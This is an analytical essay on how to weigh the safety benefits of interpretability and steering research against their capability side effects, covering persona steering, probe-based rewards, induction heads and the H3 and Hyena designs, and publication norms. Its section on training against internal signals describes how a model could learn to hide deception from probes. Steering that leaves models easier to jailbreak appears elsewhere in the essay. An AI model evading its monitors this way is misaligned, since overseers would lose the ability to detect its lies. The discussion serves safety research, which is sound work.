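A method can change a model's safety a great deal without changing its score on a capability test. In preventative steering, one use of persona vectors, a developer adds the vector for an *unwanted* trait, such as hallucination (making things up), during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. The vector already supplies the trait, so the training data put less pressure on the weights to learn it.

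*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares preventative steering with ordinary fine-tuning and with steering at run time, for two traits and three models. MMLU scores and the coherence of answers stayed essentially unchanged. Preventative steering against hallucination also cut the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench by 39 to 85 percentage points, a much larger effect than it had on hallucination itself. Steering against sycophancy shifted safety only slightly, and the direction depended on the model and the benchmark.

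If a funder divided those 39 to 85 points by a capability change of about zero, the ratio would be enormous, even though nobody had designed the vector to target harmful requests. The developer would first want to know whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests, which neither MMLU nor HarmBench measures.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering made models easier to jailbreak, although their accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA typically changed by less than 5 percent. The paper uses this small change to argue that steering itself caused the weakness, rather than general damage to the model. A 5 percent limit is reasonable for that purpose but would be too loose for the externality rule, because the 4.45-point gain on MMLU from inference-time intervention would fall below it.

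Capability can also rise unintentionally. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tests ways to stop narrow fine-tuning from making a model misbehave more broadly. One is persona-vector steering during training. As the steering strength increased from 1 to 5, the model's average score over five runs on FoQA, a question-answering test in Faroese, rose from 42.5 to 48.9 percent. The paper suggests that the vector may have prevented overfitting but leaves open whether the effect would appear in other models. If it does appear in them, a safety method with no obvious link to capability would fail the strict rule.

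### Eliciting an ability and creating one

A steering vector is too small to store many facts, so if it improves a model's answers, the model probably already had most of what it needed. Li and colleagues found that a probe reading LLaMA-7B's activations could recognise a true answer about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave one. This gap overstates the hidden knowledge, because a probe that guesses between true and false is right half the time, but it suggests the model could have done better.

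Elicitation matters more for reasoning because reasoning is useful for almost everything. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked what a reasoning model has learned that its base model lacks. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's work into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour.

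The two models then ran side by side, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next word, the autoencoder identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, and the matching vector steered the base model. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that this hybrid closed.

| Base model and reasoning model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed |
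| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B and ORZ-32B (reinforcement learning) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Same pair | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-8B (distillation) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |

Across four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, the hybrid closed about 76 percent of the gap on average while steering only 5 to 12 percent of the words. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model, so the vectors' directions mattered. Across four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, the hybrid closed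 only 11 percent of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation might reflect a failure to find good vectors, and the tests covered only mathematics.

A model can have part of an ability before fine-tuning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of thought and tries another. A vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack but didn't have that effect on the base model. So the base model already contained the direction, and fine-tuning added the mechanism that uses it to produce backtracking.

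#### What should count as a capability gain

If a method lets a model do something that no prompt, tool or steering vector could make it do before, the model is more capable by any definition, and the gain should count in full.

Elicitation is harder to score. The ability was already there, which is a reason not to count it, but eliciting it changes what the model does for the people who use or misuse it. Davidson and colleagues counted step-by-step prompting and tool use as gains for this reason, and the X-Risk Sheet includes questions about helpfulness and carrying out instructions, much of which is elicitation. A sensible compromise is to count an elicited ability to the extent that people couldn't already get it by easy and familiar means.

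On that basis the hybrid adds almost nothing. It beats the base model by 26 points on school mathematics, but anyone who can run it already has the reasoning model, which does slightly better by itself. The gain from a steering vector that works without a second model should count, because a developer who has no reasoning model could use the vector to get better reasoning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that a single trained steering vector, added at any of many layers, recovers a substantial fraction of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that such vectors often keep some of their effect in closely related models.

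Small, targeted edits to the weights need the same scrutiny because they can still have a large capabilities externality. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which rank-one changes, similar in form to ROME's, recovered 73 to 90 percent of reasoning performance.

Elicitation can count towards safety, as can lie detectors that uncover hidden skills. A developer who uses a vector to bring out a model's hidden skill at writing malware can withhold the model from release. If she instead publishes the vector with an open model, everyone who downloads both gains that capability. The vector is the same either way, so no test of the vector alone could distinguish the two cases.

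### Using internal features as a reward

Developers can also use what they read inside a model to train it. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, which is easy to get for a sum and expensive for a biography. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, got the score from probes. They trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own hallucinations, in these stages:

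1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model decides whether to keep the claim, withdraw it or replace it.
3. Another probe, one for withdrawals or one for corrections, estimates whether the response dealt with the error.
4. The reward is that estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

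Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the probes' training examples. The probes then imitated its labelling at about a ninetieth of the cost.

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors unprompted. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Applying the same monitoring and corrections to the original model, without the new training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31 percent.

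The team also ran the trained model on ten general benchmarks. MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, a set of hard science questions rose from 26.3 to 27.3, and the other eight changed by less than a point. The average change was −0.02 points. Dividing the 10 percent reduction by that average gives a ratio of −500, which shows only that capability stayed flat.

So the trained model passes the strict rule. But the 58 percent figure is for the whole system, and the benchmarks tested the model without its monitor. Prasad and colleagues report that the monitor caught 56 percent of hallucinations, and that the model corrected 22 percent of those and properly withdrew 36 percent. Out of 100 hallucinations, about 12 became correct statements and 20 became admissions of error. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, the admissions are closer to honesty, while the corrections make the system more accurate.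 Accuracy in long answers is a general capability, so a supporter of the strict rule could welcome the admissions but object to the corrections.

The technique may have a larger capability externality than the model trained with it. A reward that takes little compute, for tasks that are hard to grade, would be useful well beyond hallucinations, and Prasad and colleagues hope to use theirs to reduce sycophancy and make code less verbose. Potts remarks that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can improve models directly. If he is right, a strict rule would often discourage the methods in this group that work best.

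### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some safety researchers call training models on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" and think developers shouldn't do it at all. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* sets out their concern that the model may learn to encode the same bad thoughts in a form the detector misses. The same concern has already been raised about penalising deception.

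Suppose a model tells 100 lies in every 10,000 answers and a probe catches 90 of them, so 10 go undetected. The developer then trains the model to avoid setting off the probe, and it now tells 40 lies. If the probe still catches 90 percent, 4 go undetected. If it now catches half, 20 go undetected, and a test that counts all lies would show a 60 percent improvement even though the number of undetected lies had doubled. Measured by undetected lies, the training does harm whenever the catch rate falls below 75 percent. The safety gain in a ratio can therefore have the wrong sign if researchers measure only behaviour that the probe detects.

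One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* wants interpretability tools kept out of training so that they can still be used to test alignment. Once a company has trained a model on its probes, a clean reading from them is no longer strong evidence that the model is aligned. The commenter objected less to research than to the prospect of Goodfire being paid to help frontier companies train this way.

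The post itself defends the research. Its author doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would be good on balance, but thinks it could plausibly help a great deal and that failing to find out would be a mistake. Several safety groups have already worked on it. Behaviour alone can also be a poor training signal, because a person judging answers may reward ones that only look right.

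Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further and presents interpretability as a way to shape what a model learns from each training example. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* says this could involve splitting the weight update from an example into meaningful parts and applying only some of them. This differs from penalising a bad thought after it occurs, though the post leaves open whether the difference is enough.

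The evidence so far is encouraging, but it comes from a setup that limited how the model could fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the student model's text. The student couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations, and could fool the probes only by writing something that the frozen copy misjudged. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the student's activations as on the original's. The student also made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't just learned to say less. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but warn that this could change with more training.

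Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same procedure that had produced the training labels, so an error that Gemini tends to miss could have gone undetected both times. A model that gets a date wrong also has no incentive to conceal the error. Critics worry most about training a model not to deceive, because the model could earn the same reward by becoming honest or by becoming harder to interpret.

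A developer could reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only to check the finished model. This helps only if the reserved detectors rely on different information from the ones used in training. If two probes read nearly the same direction in the activations, a model that has learned to avoid one has probably learned to avoid the other.

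## Scoring findings that inform the design of new models

A finding about how models work is harder to score than a method for steering or training them. Researchers can test a model before and after applying a method, but a finding may not change any model until another team combines it with other ideas to design a new one. The best-documented example is the discovery of induction heads, which academic researchers used in designing H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the standard language model.

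### What an induction head does

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

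1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" now carries a record that it followed "cat".
2. At the final "cat", the induction head looks for a token that followed "cat" before, and finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to write "sat" next.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

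Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better when it has more preceding text. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

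*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later experiment that removed induction heads from models tested on artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence about one artificial task, but in-context learning covers much more.

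The original research by Olsson and colleagues had a safety purpose. In-context learning makes a model's behavior after a long input harder to anticipate, and they hoped that studying one ability that appears suddenly would help people prepare for dangerous abilities that do the same. But in-context learning is also a very useful general capability, because it lets people teach a model a task with a few examples instead of retraining it.

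### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text. If *u* is the current input, *x* the summary and *y* the output, then at step *i*

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ,

where the model learns the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Doubling the length of the text only slightly more than doubles the work. In 2022, however, these models were still worse at language than transformers.

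Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks to find out why. They cited the induction-heads paper for the claim that such tasks underlie most in-context learning. In the induction task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". The older state-space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they couldn't reliably remember particular tokens or compare tokens across a text.

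The new layer, H3, provides both abilities. It has a short-term memory of the last few tokens and a long-term memory of the whole text. When the model reads "2", its short-term memory still holds "a", and multiplying the two signals stores "2" in long-term memory. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication retrieves the "2".

| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
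| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | | |
| S4D (older state-space layer) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces (older state-space layer) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (ordinary transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. H3 alone closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The 1.3-billion version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

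Gated State Spaces barely beat guessing on the induction task, but with two attention layers it reached 19.8 in the last column of the table, 0.8 points better than the transformer. So an older layer that nobody had designed around induction heads could provide most of the newer hybrid's advantage. The added attention may have made up for the older layer's weakness, since two layers of attention are enough to form an induction head.

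Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) took the approach further in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They describe their test tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and made them harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Their Hyena layer alternates between taking a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens and multiplying the result by a signal computed from the input. H3 is the special case with two rounds of this. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 percent and H3 scored 0.6 percent.

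On ordinary text the gains were smaller. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters had a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a transformer of the same size, and took about 18 percent less compute to train. A smaller Hyena model saved almost no compute. Hyena saves compute by avoiding attention's comparisons. Their share of the total work depends on the model's width as well as the length of the text, so the 18 percent saving may not carry over to much larger models. Hyena ran faster than a highly optimised form of attention only on texts longer than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, though it was 100 times as fast at 64,000 tokens.

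#### Later designs

Later designers kept using the induction task. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a state-space model whose input determines what it retains, and reports that the model solves the task perfectly. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes H3 as the first state-space design to close most of the gap with attention. It also traces later hardware-efficient methods to FlashConv, Fu and colleagues' algorithm for speeding up state-space models. FlashConv came from work on signal processing and computer chips, so a large part of H3's influence may not come from interpretability.

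It is unclear whether any of this reached the strongest models of 2026, because the companies that build them publish little about their architectures.

### Competing readings of the example

In 2023, one forum writer presented H3 as the first real-world evidence that understanding models better helps people make them more capable, which safety researchers had mostly worried about in theory. The writer didn't expect H3 to bring powerful AI much closer and thought it unlikely that such designs would become the state of the art, but still saw the example as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. The writer also admitted that secrecy would have serious drawbacks, because publication drives scientific progress.

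Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied that H3 should hardly change anyone's view. Researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and as far as he knew, none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He argued that extra structure built into neural networks rarely survives as the networks grow. But he acknowledged that because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence that the next advance will fail, and a single success could have a very large effect.

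Another commenter was more worried, arguing that more papers used interpretability to improve capabilities than to help with alignment. The commenter thought broad attempts to understand transformers mostly produce capability gains, because those are easier to find and more people are looking for them, and recommended studying models' values instead. But broad research has also led to safety methods. Inference-time intervention, which made LLaMA more truthful, reportedly drew on an earlier study of what a small network represents when it plays Othello.

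A forum participant claimed that transparency research had produced almost no capabilities externalities, and challenged an opponent to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance in which it had been decisive. Someone offered Hyena, which did set a record, but only among models without attention and at less than a billion parameters. "Decisive" is also a demanding standard, since it implies that the advance would otherwise have come much later or not at all.

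Potts reads the history very differently. He thinks it unfair to say that interpretability hasn't improved models, and his examples include:

- a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, whose inventors used it to find a better classifier;
- induction heads, which he credits with leading to better state-space models, including H3;
- "register" tokens, which improved transformers for images;
- studies of attention that led to what he calls fundamental improvements.

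The H3 paper supports Potts's second example if "leading to" means contributing one idea among several. His broader claim depends on counting informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, while Hendrycks and his co-author excluded from what they called transparency any research that merely helps people understand models better. Potts can therefore be right that analysis has often improved models even if the forum participant is right about the narrower field.

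The definition of interpretability matters for one example. Transformers need some way to represent the order of tokens, and Potts credits careful study of the early methods with producing better ones, which helped make very long inputs possible. Chan included these improvements in his short list when asked which human-designed structures had survived scaling. If this work counts as interpretability, the field has at least one large capabilities externality, in the kind of model that people actually use.

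### Dividing the credit

Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that Hyena's 18 percent saving had held for the strongest models. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of software progress, the saving would have equaled about 40 days of progress. Suppose also that the design combined four ideas, one of them an interpretability finding, and that the designers would have needed another month without the finding. Finally, suppose a funder thinks the finding's safety benefit justifies speeding up capability progress by 12 days.

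| How to assign responsibility | Capability charged to the finding | Safety benefit minus charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 40 days | −28 days |
| Equal share among four ideas | 10 days | +2 days |
| Hastening by one month, averaged over a year | 3.3 days | +8.7 days |

So the finding does serious harm on one method and good on the other two, although nobody disagrees about what happened.

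Giving the finding full credit makes sense if the design would have been impossible without it. But the same may be true of the other three ideas, and attributing 40 days to each would give a total of 160 days for a gain of 40. Equal shares add up to the right total, but they depend on how the ideas are counted. FlashConv combines three techniques, and counting them separately would turn four ideas into six and cut the finding's share to 6.7 days.

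The hastening method compares progress with what would have happened without the finding, which is the comparison a funder needs. If the finding brings the design forward by a month, the field is 40 days ahead for that month. After that, the lead disappears unless other people used the extra month to make further advances. Averaged over a year, the lead is 40 / 12 = 3.3 days. A dangerous capability due around that month could arrive up to 40 days sooner, while one due several years later would arrive on schedule. If the designers would have needed another year without the finding, the average lead over that year would be the full 40 days.

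A funder has to apply whichever method she chooses to the safety benefit as well. If that benefit also depends on three other ideas, the project's equal share of it is 3 days, and the net result is 3 − 10 = −7 days. Supporters of a project will be tempted to claim full credit for the safety methods that others built on it while accepting only a share of the blame for the capabilities.

It is uncertain how much research on induction heads hastened H3. Two capability research teams confirmed that this research was a core motivation for their papers, and the forum writer who raised the alarm quotes an acknowledgement in the Hyena paper that says the work would have been impossible without research of this kind. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, though. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, and they also drew on a simplified form of attention and on earlier state-space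 models. A team that wanted to know why its models were worse than transformers might well have tried a memory test anyway. The induction-heads paper gave Fu and colleagues good reason to believe that such a small test mattered for real language, which probably saved time, but I would guess months rather than years.

The usual tests are of little use for judging the original finding. It passes the externality rule if the rule covers only the models in the study, because Olsson and colleagues didn't improve any of them. It fails if the rule covers what other people could do with the finding, as the X-Risk Sheet's question about facilitating research implies. A safety-capabilities ratio would need a measured safety benefit, which we don't have, and a capability gain, which depends on how we assign credit. The correlation test needs a safety benchmark, but the study measured in-context learning,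 which is a capability.

### Deciding what to publish

A researcher who can't score a finding still has to decide what to do with it. In 2023, partly because of the concern over H3, Hobbhahn and Chan proposed comparing how easily a result advances alignment with how easily it advances capabilities. They recommend making this comparison case by case.

They favour publishing by default. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and publishing lets newcomers and outsiders build on the work. It also gives researchers credibility and exposes their mistakes.

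But they also describe three ways interpretability could increase capabilities. It might improve them directly, though they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. It might motivate someone else's improvement, as with H3. Or it might supply tools that let developers see quickly whether a model has learned what they wanted, which would shorten each round of experiments.

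Other factors have little to do with capability. Companies that read about a test for deception might train their models to pass it, so Hobbhahn and Chan want to keep some tests in reserve. Publication is also irreversible, and most readers of machine learning papers don't work on alignment. However, a breakthrough that made models both more efficient and easier to understand might be better than the same progress through scale and trial and error, at least until other developers changed the design and made it opaque again.

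One proposal is to choose the audience for a result according to its potential to advance capabilities. A researcher can share a draft privately with a few trusted people, post the work on a forum for alignment researchers, release it as a preprint or submit it to a conference. Results with high capability potential should start with the smallest audience, and those with little potential can go straight to the largest. A forum post can still go viral and reach a larger audience than intended.

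The discovery of induction heads would have been hard to judge by Hobbhahn and Chan's test. The finding was foundational, which they consider the riskiest kind, so the test would probably have favoured sharing a draft privately first. H3 appeared about nine months after the paper, and a delay might have postponed it. But in March 2022 nobody could have cited H3 as a harm of publishing, and the safety benefits were just as speculative. One commenter doubted that researchers could ever apply the test in advance, because the field often needs years to learn how an insight can be used.

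#### Replies to the test

Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the induction-heads paper, thinks the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. He worries about direct effects on capabilities, and gives induction heads as an example, but thinks that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse the field. He suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. The induction-heads work would pass this test because it improved understanding. Casper agrees that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and adds that anyone who does such work should have no financial stake in the outcome.

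Lucius expects the understanding that alignment requires to bring large capability gains too. He thinks alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that is about as good as GPT-2. Interpretability research is nowhere near that, so its lack of capability gains so far doesn't reassure him.

The writer 1a3orn defended publication by comparing interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which became good through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. A secret tool gets few of those changes. This is a strong argument for sharing tools, but a weaker one for sharing a single insight that other people could use immediately. Another commenter pointed out that interpretability might settle disagreements about how hard alignment is. If alignment turned out to be very hard, published results could help persuade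 governments to act, even if they brought nobody closer to a solution.

An academic in the discussion said that many of his colleagues already published capabilities research, and he thought some of them would switch to interpretability if it were interesting and prestigious. They would probably choose topics useful for both safety and capabilities, but he considered even that an improvement on what they were doing.

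### Sharing within a trusted network

Soares wished for a closed research community, a middle course between publishing everything and keeping each result inside one team. Its members could come from different organisations and would promise not to use each other's findings to advance the frontier of capabilities. He doesn't want all interpretability research to go private at once, and he thinks stopping the open publication of direct capabilities research is much more urgent.

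He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closing the field would slow its growth. But he expects that if interpretability ever becomes good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers will find serious capability improvements first. They would therefore need to start keeping their work private before that happens.

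Members would find it difficult to know when to close the network, because closing too early would lose years of outside help and closing too late would mean the dangerous insight had already been published. They would also have to build trust in advance, since they could hardly vet each other and agree on rules in the week after a breakthrough. Lucius suggested starting with honour-based confidentiality agreements, and another commenter imagined a website where authors choose their readers, who promise not to use the work for capabilities.

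Such promises are hardest to keep inside companies that build frontier models. Anthropic published the induction-heads paper and also trains such models. If its interpretability team had shared the finding only with a trusted network, colleagues who train Anthropic's models might still have learned of it, even if the Stanford researchers behind H3 had not. A closed network could therefore give the largest developers a private advantage, unless its members also kept findings from their own employers.

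Secrecy would also have meant knowing less about induction heads themselves. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), all at ETH Zurich, studied how the heads form in a simplified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance. They also found that the time a head takes to appear grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. This is a step towards the better understanding of suddenly appearing abilities that Olsson and colleagues had hoped for, and it came from people who might never have been in the network with access to secret findings. The timing result could also help someone decide how long to train a model.
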